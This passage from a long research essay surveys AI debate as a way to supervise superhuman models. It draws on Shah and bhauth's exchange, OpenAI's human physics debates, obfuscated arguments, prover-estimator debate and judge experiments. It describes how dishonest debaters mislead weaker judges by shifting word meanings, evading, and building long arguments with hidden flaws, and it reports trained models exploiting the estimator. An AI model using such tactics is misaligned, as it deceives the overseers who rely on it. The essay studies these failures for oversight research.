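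This condition is demanding because it covers the hunches that bhauth raised at the start. If a network's hunches about failing machines have been right in the past, a sensible observer would trust them, so a universal debate has to bring out what the network has learned. The essay suggests doing this by checking how well a rule predicted known cases, inferring from this that the rule is probably true, and then working out what it implies. A boss might accept a rule because all 600 machines it predicted would stop did stop, without understanding what the rule is about. This partly answers the question about energy, since a record of success can sometimes replace an explanation. But somebody still has to judge whether the box is the same kind of case as the 600 machines.

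The essay also warns that giving a person arbitrarily complex material is likely to lead to bad behaviour, so it proposes restricting people to inputs small enough for them to handle reasonably. An explanation would then reach people in small pieces, and perhaps no one person would ever understand the whole concept. According to the essay, the practical versions of debate it describes, with imperfectly trained debaters, do not seem plausibly universal without some additional mechanism.

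### Copies of one model

Near the end of the thread, Shah gave a reason not to model AI debate on human disagreement. He wrote that people who disagree tend to focus on "getting both people to understand their position", and that the theory of debate does not require this.

Taken literally, the remark is about the two people who disagree. In an ordinary disagreement, each person also judges the other's argument. The critic can change the inventor's mind only if he understands her case, so it makes sense for her to try to be understood. In a debate she needs only the boss's vote, and it doesn't matter whether the inventor is persuaded.

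However, the debaters in an AI debate are supposed to understand each other from the start, because one model plays both sides. Two people can take a long time to find out what they each mean by "energy", but two copies of a model should already agree. Shah's hope that the critic knows the trick depends on this assumption, which is weaker if two different models debate or if one copy has read something the other has not.

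The remark is not directly about the judge, unlike the statement about oversight without understanding. The boss is still a person listening to someone who knows far more, so bhauth's point about gaps between people applies. If debate overcomes the gap, it does so by recursion and by giving the boss more time than people usually have in an argument. Shah also pointed to the PSPACE result, because it covers trees of argument far larger than any people go through when they disagree.

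bhauth also objected to cross-examination on the grounds that both debaters are the same AI, so the critic should be as inconsistent as the inventor. Shah replied that honest answers stay the same across contexts and only a dishonest debater has to change them. If he already had an honest strategy, bhauth asked, why not just question it? Shah answered that penalising inconsistency gives honest debaters an advantage, which training should reinforce.

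bhauth thought that this gave the debater two conflicting goals, to argue for its assigned side and to keep its answers on subarguments fixed. The conflict is real if the experimenters assign the sides, because a model that has to defend the box must contradict what it would say elsewhere. It is much weaker in the original proposal, where each debater chooses its own answer and can avoid the penalty by choosing one it believes. bhauth also asked how to count inconsistencies when several subarguments depend on the same deeper one, and Shah referred bhauth to other work on cross-examination without giving a rule.

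### Voting on the answer or on the argument

In Shah's version, the boss rules on one claim and ignores everything else, including their own opinion of the box. The alternative is to vote for whichever answer seems true. Abram Demski's *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020) compares rules of both kinds on the task of adding a long list of numbers before a judge who can add only two at a time.

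Having the judge vote for the answer they believe works badly here. A judge who distrusts the debaters can check a few sums but not the many claims about parts of the list, which isn't enough to establish the total. A judge who trusts the first debater, who had first choice of answer, believes the total without any argument. Catching that debater in a lie about one part of the list may not matter, since the lie could be a slip that leaves the total unaffected. Neither judge gives the debaters a reason to split the list into checkable parts, so training won't teach them to do it.

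Demski then considered having the judge rule on which debater was refuted. School debating often treats an unanswered point as established, and he thought this rewards whoever speaks last. He also tried a rule by which the first debater to say something the judge recognises as false loses. If neither does, the judge votes for the side they believe. He wrote a parody in which one AI says the sum is 92 and refuses to elaborate. The other says it is 91, the sum of 50 and 41. The first AI calls its opponent a liar, points out that the judge trusts whoever answers first, and wins. In the prime-counting debate, the rules prevented such a refusal by making Alice split her total.

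Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, suggested that the judge should assume debaters could have defended every unchallenged statement in a slightly shorter debate. The AI that offers 50 and 41 would then beat the one that offers only 92, unless its opponent challenges one of the two numbers. Under the rules OpenAI used at the end of 2019, a challenge moved the debate to the disputed claim, and that claim alone decided the result. When no time is left, the judge should give a best guess and doubt anything that is not evident. Christiano acknowledged that his assumption is false early in training. Even at the end of training, an unchallenged statement shows only that neither debater expects to gain much from challenging it.

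Under this rule, the boss accepts that electricity is a form of energy because the inventor did not dispute it. The boss is judging the inventor's incentives, which requires no physics.

Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, preferred a judge who states an honest opinion, and proposed making up for the weak early signal with extra training data, such as debates between people. But she had in mind a different kind of debate, with yes-or-no questions, fixed sides, and answers that the system can explain fully to a person, even if it finds them much faster than people could. She was sceptical about arguments too large to explain. Demski said he felt a lot better about her version. A judge's belief is more reliable in Kosoy's debate because the judge has followed the whole explanation. The boss, who has not followed one, would vote for the inventor because the box produced some electricity.

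Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* takes an intermediate approach. The judge assesses each new statement on its merits, assuming only that nobody will refute it later. In his example, one AI advises someone who has found $100 to buy a kitten. The other objects that the person's next apartment might not allow pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for the office instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts, and the second concedes. A debater who refutes a statement gains one point, and the opponent loses two. If the opponent lost only one, a debater whose false reply fooled the judge and was then refuted would break even, so a losing debater might as well try one.

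The scheme assumes that every bad argument has an explanation of what is wrong with it. Shah objected that this would not be enough if every good argument also had a convincing but false rebuttal, since no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions could then make honesty the only stable strategy. Demski conceded this for sufficiently clever debaters but hoped that honest rebuttals would at least be easier to find during training. He also thought that judging every claim on its merits might reduce the power of debate from PSPACE to NP, because the judge does the checking that Christiano's rule leaves to the debaters.

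### What the boss must be able to check

Shah's reply to Demski states most exactly what he requires of a judge, which he calls weak factored cognition. Every question must have a tree of subquestions that leads to the correct answer. A person can directly verify the answers at the ends of the tree. Everywhere else, given correct answers to the subquestions below, a person can verify that the right answer follows and never accepts a wrong one. The debaters have to find the tree, and the judge has to be able to check any part of it.

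This supports Shah's claim that the boss can rule correctly without understanding most of the critic's case. It also shows why bhauth's question about energy matters. The boss sees only one path through the tree, but the inventor helps to choose it. If the boss would misjudge one claim, a dishonest inventor can dispute only that claim, and under the rule that rewards precise objections, the debate goes straight to it. The boss therefore needs less knowledge than Kosoy's judge but must be competent to judge any claim the inventor might dispute.

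bhauth's comparison with people is weaker evidence. Most arguments between people are short, and the participants don't narrow them down to one claim or pay a price for being caught out. Their failures show that listeners often can't follow a better-informed speaker, but they don't show that the same listeners would misjudge a small claim at the end of a well-run debate. Shah's expectation of a small gap is also a forecast. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, published in 2026, he said that he first became worried about misaligned AI partly because superhuman models might make arguments that people struggle to follow. He said that this was basically not true of current systems, so the success of today's alignment methods is little evidence about that problem. Later experiments measure what happens when the judge is weaker than the debaters, though mostly on questions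 that people can already answer.

Shah and bhauth never worked through the case bhauth cared about most, a debate over conservation of energy with no authorities to cite. Shah thought a larger debate could probably handle it, but he found it hard to play out because he did not know in enough detail why physicists believe energy is conserved.

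## Physics debates between people

In the second half of 2019, five years before Shah and bhauth argued about a hypothetical physics debate, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving ran real ones at OpenAI. People who understood a physics problem stood in for highly capable AI systems and argued before a judge who did not understand it. One debater defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended an answer that was clearly worse.

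In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain the purpose of these debates with the example of a layperson who hires a physicist. If the layperson pays according to how good the answers look, the physicist will give lazy and incorrect answers. A model that knows far more physics than its raters has the same incentive as the physicist. Rules that get honest answers out of human experts might also work for training AI systems. If no such rules exist, it will probably be hard to supervise superhuman experts too.

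### Puzzles that confuse attentive people

The team first tried several kinds of question, including some about a text that the debaters could read in full but the judge saw only in short quotations. They settled on *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful use of concepts and very little calculation, because they wanted concepts the judge would find unfamiliar and confusing. One puzzle concerns an ice cube with a large air bubble in it, floating in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

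A good question was one that smart, attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with no single argument that settled it. The debaters' knowledge of the answer also had to come from understanding the problem. A question about slinky springs didn't meet this requirement, because videos show exactly how a slinky behaves but the debaters couldn't find a compelling explanation of why.

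In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed. The team then brought in very smart and motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but their verdicts were still unreliable.

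The researchers then stopped looking for small statistical gains and set a target that judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. In theory, the honest debater has a systematic advantage, so rules that work should make that advantage large enough for the participants to notice. A high threshold is also quicker to check than a small difference between two conditions.

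Free-text debates failed largely because the dishonest debater could avoid committing to a position. In one debate about the ice, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The opponent, not wanting to answer, asked what "density varying" meant and added a new question to take control of the exchange. Judges struggled to remember which objections a debater had dealt with, and in many debates both sides repeated their most compelling point in slightly different words. A dishonest debater could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true statements within that framework. The honest debater then had to spend the debate attacking the opponent's account, which seemed to work less well than presenting their own.

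### Ruling on one narrow claim

The team replaced free text with a fixed format:

1. One debater defends a claim, and the other defends an objection to it. Each writes a supporting argument of two to four smaller claims without seeing the other's, in at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater raises objections to parts of the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument it was aimed at.
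4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its depth limit, the judge decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the whole debate.

Judges read earlier rounds only for context. The team told them that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and make true claims. A judge who catches a debater lying or misleading can therefore decide against that debater, and can assume that any claim both debaters accept is true. Detecting one lie is much easier than judging which of two arguments about buoyancy is stronger overall.

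In training, both debaters might lie, so the judge's assumption that one is honest could be false. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is still the best strategy if an honest debater beats every dishonest one in front of such a judge, however the judge rules when both lie. But they worried that the reward would favour complete honesty without reliably favouring a debater who lies a bit less. A model that starts out dishonest might then have no gradual route towards honesty.

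### The iceberg's displacement

Once the debates narrowed to single claims, dishonest debaters started to exploit ambiguous words. In one debate about an iceberg, the dishonest side argued that when its air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

Suppose the iceberg has 1,000 cubic centimetres of ice, weighing 920 grams, and a sealed bubble of 200 cubic centimetres near the bottom. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so 920 cubic centimetres of the iceberg are below the waterline, of which 200 are air and 720 are ice. When the bubble opens, water replaces the air, and the ice settles lower until 920 cubic centimetres of it are below the waterline.

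| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before | After | Has it increased? | Would an increase raise the water? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice below the waterline | 720 cm³ | 920 cm³ | Yes | No, because the ice can take the place of air |
| Ice and air below the waterline | 920 cm³ | 920 cm³ | No | Yes |

Alice claims that the displacement increases (X) and that if it increases, the water spills over (X implies Y). If Bob disputes the increase, she says she meant the ice alone. That claim, X1, is true but doesn't imply Y. If he disputes that an increase would make the water spill, she says she meant the ice and air together. An increase in that volume (X2) would make the water spill, but that volume hasn't increased.

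Here the judge's lack of understanding does harm. A judge who doesn't understand buoyancy won't know to ask which volume she meant. They hear a sensible defence of whichever claim Bob attacks, and recursion has removed the other claim from view. Checking the form of the argument, as the functor judge did, doesn't help, because "The gleb rises; if the gleb rises, the water spills; so the water spills" is valid.

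Bob could explain that Alice has changed her meaning, but he has only a few dozen words to do it, and the judge is unfamiliar with both meanings. Barnes and colleagues found that this sometimes worked, but not reliably. The judge can't just punish ambiguity, because honest debaters are ambiguous too. For example, "displacement" could also refer to the air the iceberg pushes aside, and "weight" could mean the force of gravity or the slightly smaller net downward force, since air buoys the iceberg up a little. When a word has only two meanings, Bob can ask which one Alice intends. The problem is more serious for concepts that would take more text to define than the judge can read.

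### Asking a copy that doesn't know what comes next

The team's remedy was cross-examination, which Shah later proposed using against the inventor of the box. Bob questions a copy of Alice from the moment she made her statement. The copy doesn't know which claim Bob will attack, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time unless Bob quotes an answer.

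In the write-up's sample debate, Alice says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to her claim that there are five up to 10, when there are four, and then to her claim that there are two "between 5 and 10". Suppose she has also said, correctly, that there are three primes up to 5. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, there are two, 5 and 7, but Alice has counted 5 twice, so her total of five is one too high. If it excludes 5, she hasn't counted any prime twice, but her claim of two is false because 7 is the only prime in that range.

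Bob asks a copy to define the phrase using the signs <, > and =. The copy says it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Bob now knows that the count is wrong and attacks it. If the copy had included 5, he would have attacked the way Alice combined the halves. Either way, the judge only needs to know what the copy said and whether a few small numbers are prime.

In the iceberg debate, Bob asks copies of Alice whether "displacement" covers the ice alone or the ice and the air. From either answer, he learns which of Alice's two claims to attack. If the copies give different answers, he can show the judge the contradiction. If they refuse to answer, he can rephrase the question and then quote the refusal. Barnes and colleagues hoped this would be enough, but they thought there might still be a dishonest strategy that combined evasion with some inconsistency.

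In these debates, a debater could ask the opponent the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer they liked. This exposes a debater who has no fixed meaning in mind, but it can also hurt honest debaters. Someone who makes a mistake once in a hundred answers has about a one in ten chance of making at least one mistake in ten answers, and the opponent can quote it.

In theory, cross-examination raises the limit on what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP resembles NP, except that the proposed solution may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. An example is scheduling more talks than anyone could list, given a short rule for which talks may not overlap. Alice claims to have a timetable without clashes, but it is too long for the judge to read. Bob asks one copy of Alice when a certain talk takes place and another copy when a conflicting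 talk does. The copies can't confer, so they can answer consistently only from a timetable that Alice fixed in advance. If that timetable contains a clash, Bob shows the judge the two answers that reveal it. If Alice has no fixed timetable, he asks different copies the same question until they disagree.

People can't be copied, so the researchers had to approximate questioning a copy of a debater from earlier in the debate. One method relied on the debaters' good faith. Whenever an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters went back to the relevant round, agreed on what the answer would have been and replayed the debate from there. In another method, which the researchers hadn't tried by the time of the write-up, each debater would have a partner outside the room who read only the early part of the debate and answered the same question. The opposing team would win if it could tell the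 two answers apart.

Cross-examination may also make training unstable. Alice wants her copies to agree with her but be hard for Bob to predict, and if one model plays everyone, Bob is a copy too. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which teammates lose unless they make the same move but cannot secretly coordinate. They suspected that this game had no equilibrium, which would be a problem because the method's guarantees are about equilibria.

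The team kept changing the rules through 2020, and *Debate update*, which Barnes and Christiano published that December, lists the changes. Debaters now argued about which of two answers was better, because asking whether a single claim is true can lead to disputes about words. Every round also included the question of which answer the claims supported when taken together, so that the honest debater could attack a misleading picture built from true statements. A debater lost a little of their score for choosing where the debate went next, which stopped a dishonest one from returning to the same question forever.

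They also changed how they scored probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. In 98 cases out of 100, the claim is true and the exaggeration looks slightly better than the honest 98%. A debater rewarded for the number of wins would learn to exaggerate. The new score measured how strongly the outcome favoured one debater's probability over the other's, so the large losses in the other two cases outweighed the 98 tiny gains.

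### A wrong argument that nobody could fault

One failure remained. Barnes was playing both debaters on a puzzle about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer. By Bernoulli's principle, the pressure in a fluid at a given height is lower where it flows faster. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and should therefore squirt water farther. As the honest debater, she was pretty sure this argument was wrong but couldn't identify the faulty step.

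The rules treat an argument as correct if the opponent can't show a flaw in it, so the wrong answer would stand. To decide that the perpetual-motion argument was more convincing, the judge would have to weigh two whole arguments about fluids, which the format was meant to avoid.

Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest argument can be consistent. A difference in knowledge between the debaters can't explain the problem either, since one person played both. Shah conceded that his replies about the box would fail in this situation.

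Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is long and contains a few fatal errors that neither debater can find. As far as they could tell, they could build one for every physics question they had been studying. They couldn't see how the judge would tell it from an honest argument, which can also be long and fail because of a single error.

They gave a recipe for building one in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater knows, is equally likely to be true or false, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. The first is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. She then defends each claim in the same way, using another statement that seems equally likely to be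 true or false. She now has four claims, and still only one is false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which.

Bob has to steer the debate to the false claim. If he knew which half contained it at each split, he would reach it in ten choices, and the judge would check one claim. Because he doesn't know, he guesses at each split, and his chance of reaching the false claim is 1 in 1,024. The judge is equally competent in both cases, so the outcome depends on how much Bob knows.

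Checking claims at random would not help the judge much either. Suppose the judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw, and then correctly checks 100 of the 1,024 claims. All 100 will hold up if the argument is sound, but they will also hold up about 90% of the time if it has one flaw. A clean result therefore raises the judge's confidence that the argument is sound from 50% to only about 53%.

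In a physics debate about pipes, Alice can't use arbitrary statements, because the judge would notice that they are irrelevant. She picks claims that would probably be true if her answer were right, that have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, and that an honest debater might well make. Barnes and Christiano also illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. Standard tests quickly show that it isn't prime. Alice says that it is, because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but Bob can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. They don't think this would defeat a real debate, since Bob could probably persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments were harder to counter because Bob had no similar point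 to make.

It is unclear how general the problem is. The examples came from a small team's own debates, and when a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically. The same reader suggested that Bob should start a debate about whether Alice's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that it would work. An expert may be suspicious only because they have done many physics problems and feel that this approach will get messy, which is hard to defend step by step.

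### Why the honest argument is so long

Bob's ignorance causes the failure, but the argument is long partly because the judge doesn't know physics. As with the inventor's box, a claim that a physicist can dismiss in one sentence may take many steps to refute for a layperson. Barnes and Christiano write that an expert's own reasons can have a very different structure from any argument a layperson could check. Even a debater who knows the right answer may therefore be unable to follow the version written for the judge. Explaining to the judge what energy is would shorten the argument and might bring it back to concepts Bob can work with.

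A long honest argument also requires an unusually precise judge. Barnes and Christiano expanded honest arguments for two of the puzzles and had about 30 claims in each before they were halfway. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater on the final claims, and they thought this requirement was probably unreasonable. Someone who is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only about 37% sure that all of them are right.

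The judges in the later debates resembled those the theory assumes, since they could think carefully but didn't know much physics. The team accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

The problem led Barnes and Christiano to claim much less than the NEXP result, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters can only do polynomial-time work, they wrote, people can trust only conclusions in MA, a class much like NP except that the checker may use random numbers. Roughly, these are conclusions for which the debaters can write out the whole argument. The debaters might as well write it out, then, and have a model trained to imitate a person check every line. Debate might still verify arguments too large for an unaided person, but those arguments would have to be small compared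 with the computation used in training.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate, a protocol that doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares them to a programmer and a code reviewer. A reviewer often can't find the bug but can tell from the structure of the code where bugs are likely, and can ask for tests.

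In the version of July 2026, a debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true. Alice gets a small starting reward if Bob's estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it by a rule everyone has accepted.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely different combinations are.
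4. If Bob's new probabilities imply a different figure for the original claim from the one he gave before, Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
5. Alice picks a subclaim and the steps repeat from her verdict on Bob's probability, with larger rewards each time.
6. At the bottom, the judge rules on one claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's last probability was from the truth.

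The debate between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of a thousand steps, one of which is false. She splits the argument into ten parts, each part into ten pieces, and each piece into ten single steps. Bob knows that the answer is false, so he gives it a probability of zero. He says that exactly one of the ten parts must be false but that he can't tell which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one part, and Bob gives each of its ten pieces 99%. He gives each single step 99.9%.

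Bob's figures agree with one another at every stage, so Alice gains nothing from inconsistency. At the end, the judge checks one step. If Alice has said that Bob's 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 in the 999 cases out of 1,000 where the step is true and loses 0.999 in the remaining case, so her average gain is exactly zero. She also misses the starting reward she would have had with the correct answer, because Bob disagreed with hers.

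Bob has won without knowing where the flaw was. He only needed to be appropriately uncertain about the steps, and Alice couldn't improve on his odds because she didn't know where it was either. If she had known, she could have exploited his odds by steering towards a claim she knew was sound. The theorem therefore assumes that Bob can draw on whatever Alice knows. Irving told a reader who asked about this that the protocol needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows", and that it would fail if Alice were a very different or stronger model.

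### Arguments that can survive an error

Bob can give the same odds when all thousand of Alice's steps are correct. He falsely claims that exactly one step is wrong and that he can't say which, and he gives 0%, 90%, 99% and 99.9% as before. His figures are just as consistent, and when the judge confirms the last step, Alice gains 0.001. If the designers have set the rewards to grow fourfold each round, she would have gained about 0.004 against an honest Bob, so Bob does better by lying. The rules hardly distinguish Alice's sound argument from the faulty one.

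The stability assumption excludes arguments of this kind by requiring that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the main claim only slightly. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with ρ, the largest factor by which such errors can grow. It is 10 for the ten-way splits above and about 4 for a two-thirds majority. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a drug. To deny that majority, Bob's doubts about the 66 studies must add up to at least 17 studies, an average of 26% per study. Alice can pick a study that he has doubted at least that much and show that he was wrong about it.

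A protocol could allow a larger ρ, but the number of debates needed again grows like ρᵈ over d rounds. The thousand steps would need about a thousand debates, so the judge might as well check every step.

Stability matters only when Alice is right. If she is wrong, Bob can spread his doubt over her subclaims whether or not the argument is stable, and she gains nothing on average. Without stability, the protocol fails to reward some correct answers but doesn't start rewarding false ones, so its designers say it needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. An AI system trained this way might be unable to defend a correct mathematical proof. The designers suggest having a computer check proofs and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

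Barnes had posed the problem as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and noted that one can always be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. In comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a short forum post about the protocol, she praised the mathematics but didn't think it solved her original examples, because stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate. Irving agreed that the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes's remaining hopes were that obfuscated arguments rarely come up in practice, or that someone finds a way to show the judge that a debater would have noticed any flaw.

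Another approach is to look for stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that these exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, using a method of correcting errors by majority vote that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. If three independent measurements are each 90% likely to be right, the majority is right about 97% of the time. If all three came from the same faulty gauge, that figure could be as low as 90%, or even lower if the measurements tend to be wrong two at a time. Someone has to determine whether the measurements are independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could. The judge would need some knowledge of how people made the measurements, which is more than it takes to check a single reading.

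Another reader asked what would happen if people had a consistent bias, such as finding unpleasant claims improbable. Irving replied that this could make the result unsafe even before debate training. He was particularly worried about plans to use AI systems for safety research, because people like to believe that new safety schemes will work.

### What the 2026 work adds

The 2025 theorem's definition of stability contained an error, which Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected before joining the paper as authors. The corrected theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists and needs to consult Alice only a limited number of times. But that limit grows very fast with the number of subclaims per split. For the ten-way splits in the example, one factor in the limit is about a billion, so Alice has to use only a few subclaims at a time. The proof's procedure for constructing Bob can't be run because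 it needs the correct answers, so in practice training would have to find him.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's in a complicated way. Li and colleagues removed both limits in October 2026. Their protocol lets Bob win by showing that an argument is too sensitive. Honesty is then the best strategy on each individual question, whatever the opponent does. The protocol covers the same class of problems, so a correct argument that needs all of its thousand steps still loses.

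Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested prover-estimator debate with real language models and report that it consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. They updated the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round, because the theory recommends letting the estimator adapt to the prover. The models either learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into debates that carried no information. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the behavior rewarded at equilibrium and the behavior this kind of training can find, and argue that larger models alone wouldn't fix it.

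Their experiment used very small models, so it doesn't test that last claim. It also departed from the protocol by scoring the estimator on how well its probabilities matched the correct answers for the subclaims, whereas the theorem requires the score to depend on the prover losing. In a comparison run without training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, and the scoring counted this as a perfect prediction. The failure is still a warning, because the theorem assumes that players find their best replies, and these models didn't.

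The judge in this test wasn't the weaker party either. Guan and Hou assumed that anyone with basic reading skills could answer the final questions, and they used much stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, as judges. No one in the experiment had to judge a case like the iceberg's displacement, where the debaters understood a concept that the judge did not.

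## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the evidence

In the physics debates, the debaters understood something that the judge did not, a gap that researchers can't easily create. Hiding information from the judge is a simpler way to make the judge weaker. Irving and colleagues suggested this in 2018, describing it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", and first tried it on pictures of handwritten digits.

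### Six pixels of a digit

The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of digits. Two programs saw the whole picture. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They could argue only by revealing pixels from the pen strokes, and they took turns until the judge had seen 4 or 6. The judge was a neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise digits from a few random stroke pixels.

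| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player's wins if the liar can change its digit | Honest player's wins if the liar names its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The 59.4% and 88.9% figures are not quite comparable. On random pixels the judge picks from ten digits, but when the liar has named its digit, the judge only compares two. On the other hand, the liar had nine attempts at each picture, one for each wrong digit, and won if any of them succeeded. When the liar doesn't have to commit, the judge again picks from ten digits, and any wrong pick counts as a win for the liar. The honest player still wins more often than the judge is right on random pixels, but by a much smaller margin. Making the liar commit to one claim matters here, as it did when Alice committed to one line of the functor proof as the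 first mistake.

The judge received no reasons because the debaters had none. They chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game and checking how this particular judge network would respond. The verdicts were still mostly right, so this is a clear example of a judge deciding correctly without understanding either side's case.

The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, because the honest player would want to refute that by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules allowed only pixels with ink. Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably explains the pattern. They didn't run a version in which one player picks all the pixels, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having an opponent from the effect of seeing well-chosen pixels.

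Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with words. The debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each debater may reveal a single pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice replies that grass would also be green just above or below the spot. Bob has to keep inventing explanations until the two disagree about one pixel, which Alice can reveal. Often she doesn't need to reveal a pixel, because if she lied about a colour, Bob could reveal the spot and win, so the judge can believe her if he doesn't. In informal games, they found it extremely difficult to lie.

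The game works because the debaters cannot fake the pixels they show the judge. Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin.

### Stories that the judge has no time to read

Later experiments replaced the picture with a story. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Researchers usually assign one debater to the correct answer and another to the most tempting wrong one.

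Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 writers to argue for one of two answers to a question about a story, in at most 500 characters and supported by one to three short passages from the story. When a judge chose the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong. The 194 judges, all workers on Mechanical Turk, could open the whole story but had only 90 seconds, which was enough time to search it but not to read it all.

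Judges who had only the story chose correctly 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. When they also had the selected passages, they were correct 72% to 74% of the time. Adding the arguments to the passages did not help, and accuracy was 68% to 72%. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said that they had ignored the arguments, some of them only after being misled.

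Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither writer answered the other, so they added rebuttals in a second experiment, described in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The 16 judges had done well in a trial and had up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges who saw the story and the selected passages were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the opening arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and after the rebuttals, 72.2%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers also recorded how sure the judges were and let them abstain. A larger penalty for wrong guesses made judges abstain more often, but the arguments still made no reliable difference.

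One question from this experiment shows why a genuine passage may not settle a debate. An alien ship has captured some people, and the question asks about its main concern. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the line in which the ship says that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, but they disagreed about who the masters were. The honest writer's best point was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which no passage can prove. A judge can still reason as in the game with one pixel. If the story mentioned bounty hunters, the other writer would have quoted the mention, but that writer offered only "context clues".

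### People from a debating team

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University gave the judge no direct access to the story. The 19 participants, 12 of them from the university's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were word for word. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop.

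Judges gave a probability for each answer. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who stopped at 90% after two extra rounds would score about −0.25 if right and −3.4 if wrong, while one who gave 50% with no extra rounds would score −1. The score therefore rewarded accurate confidence as well as correct verdicts.

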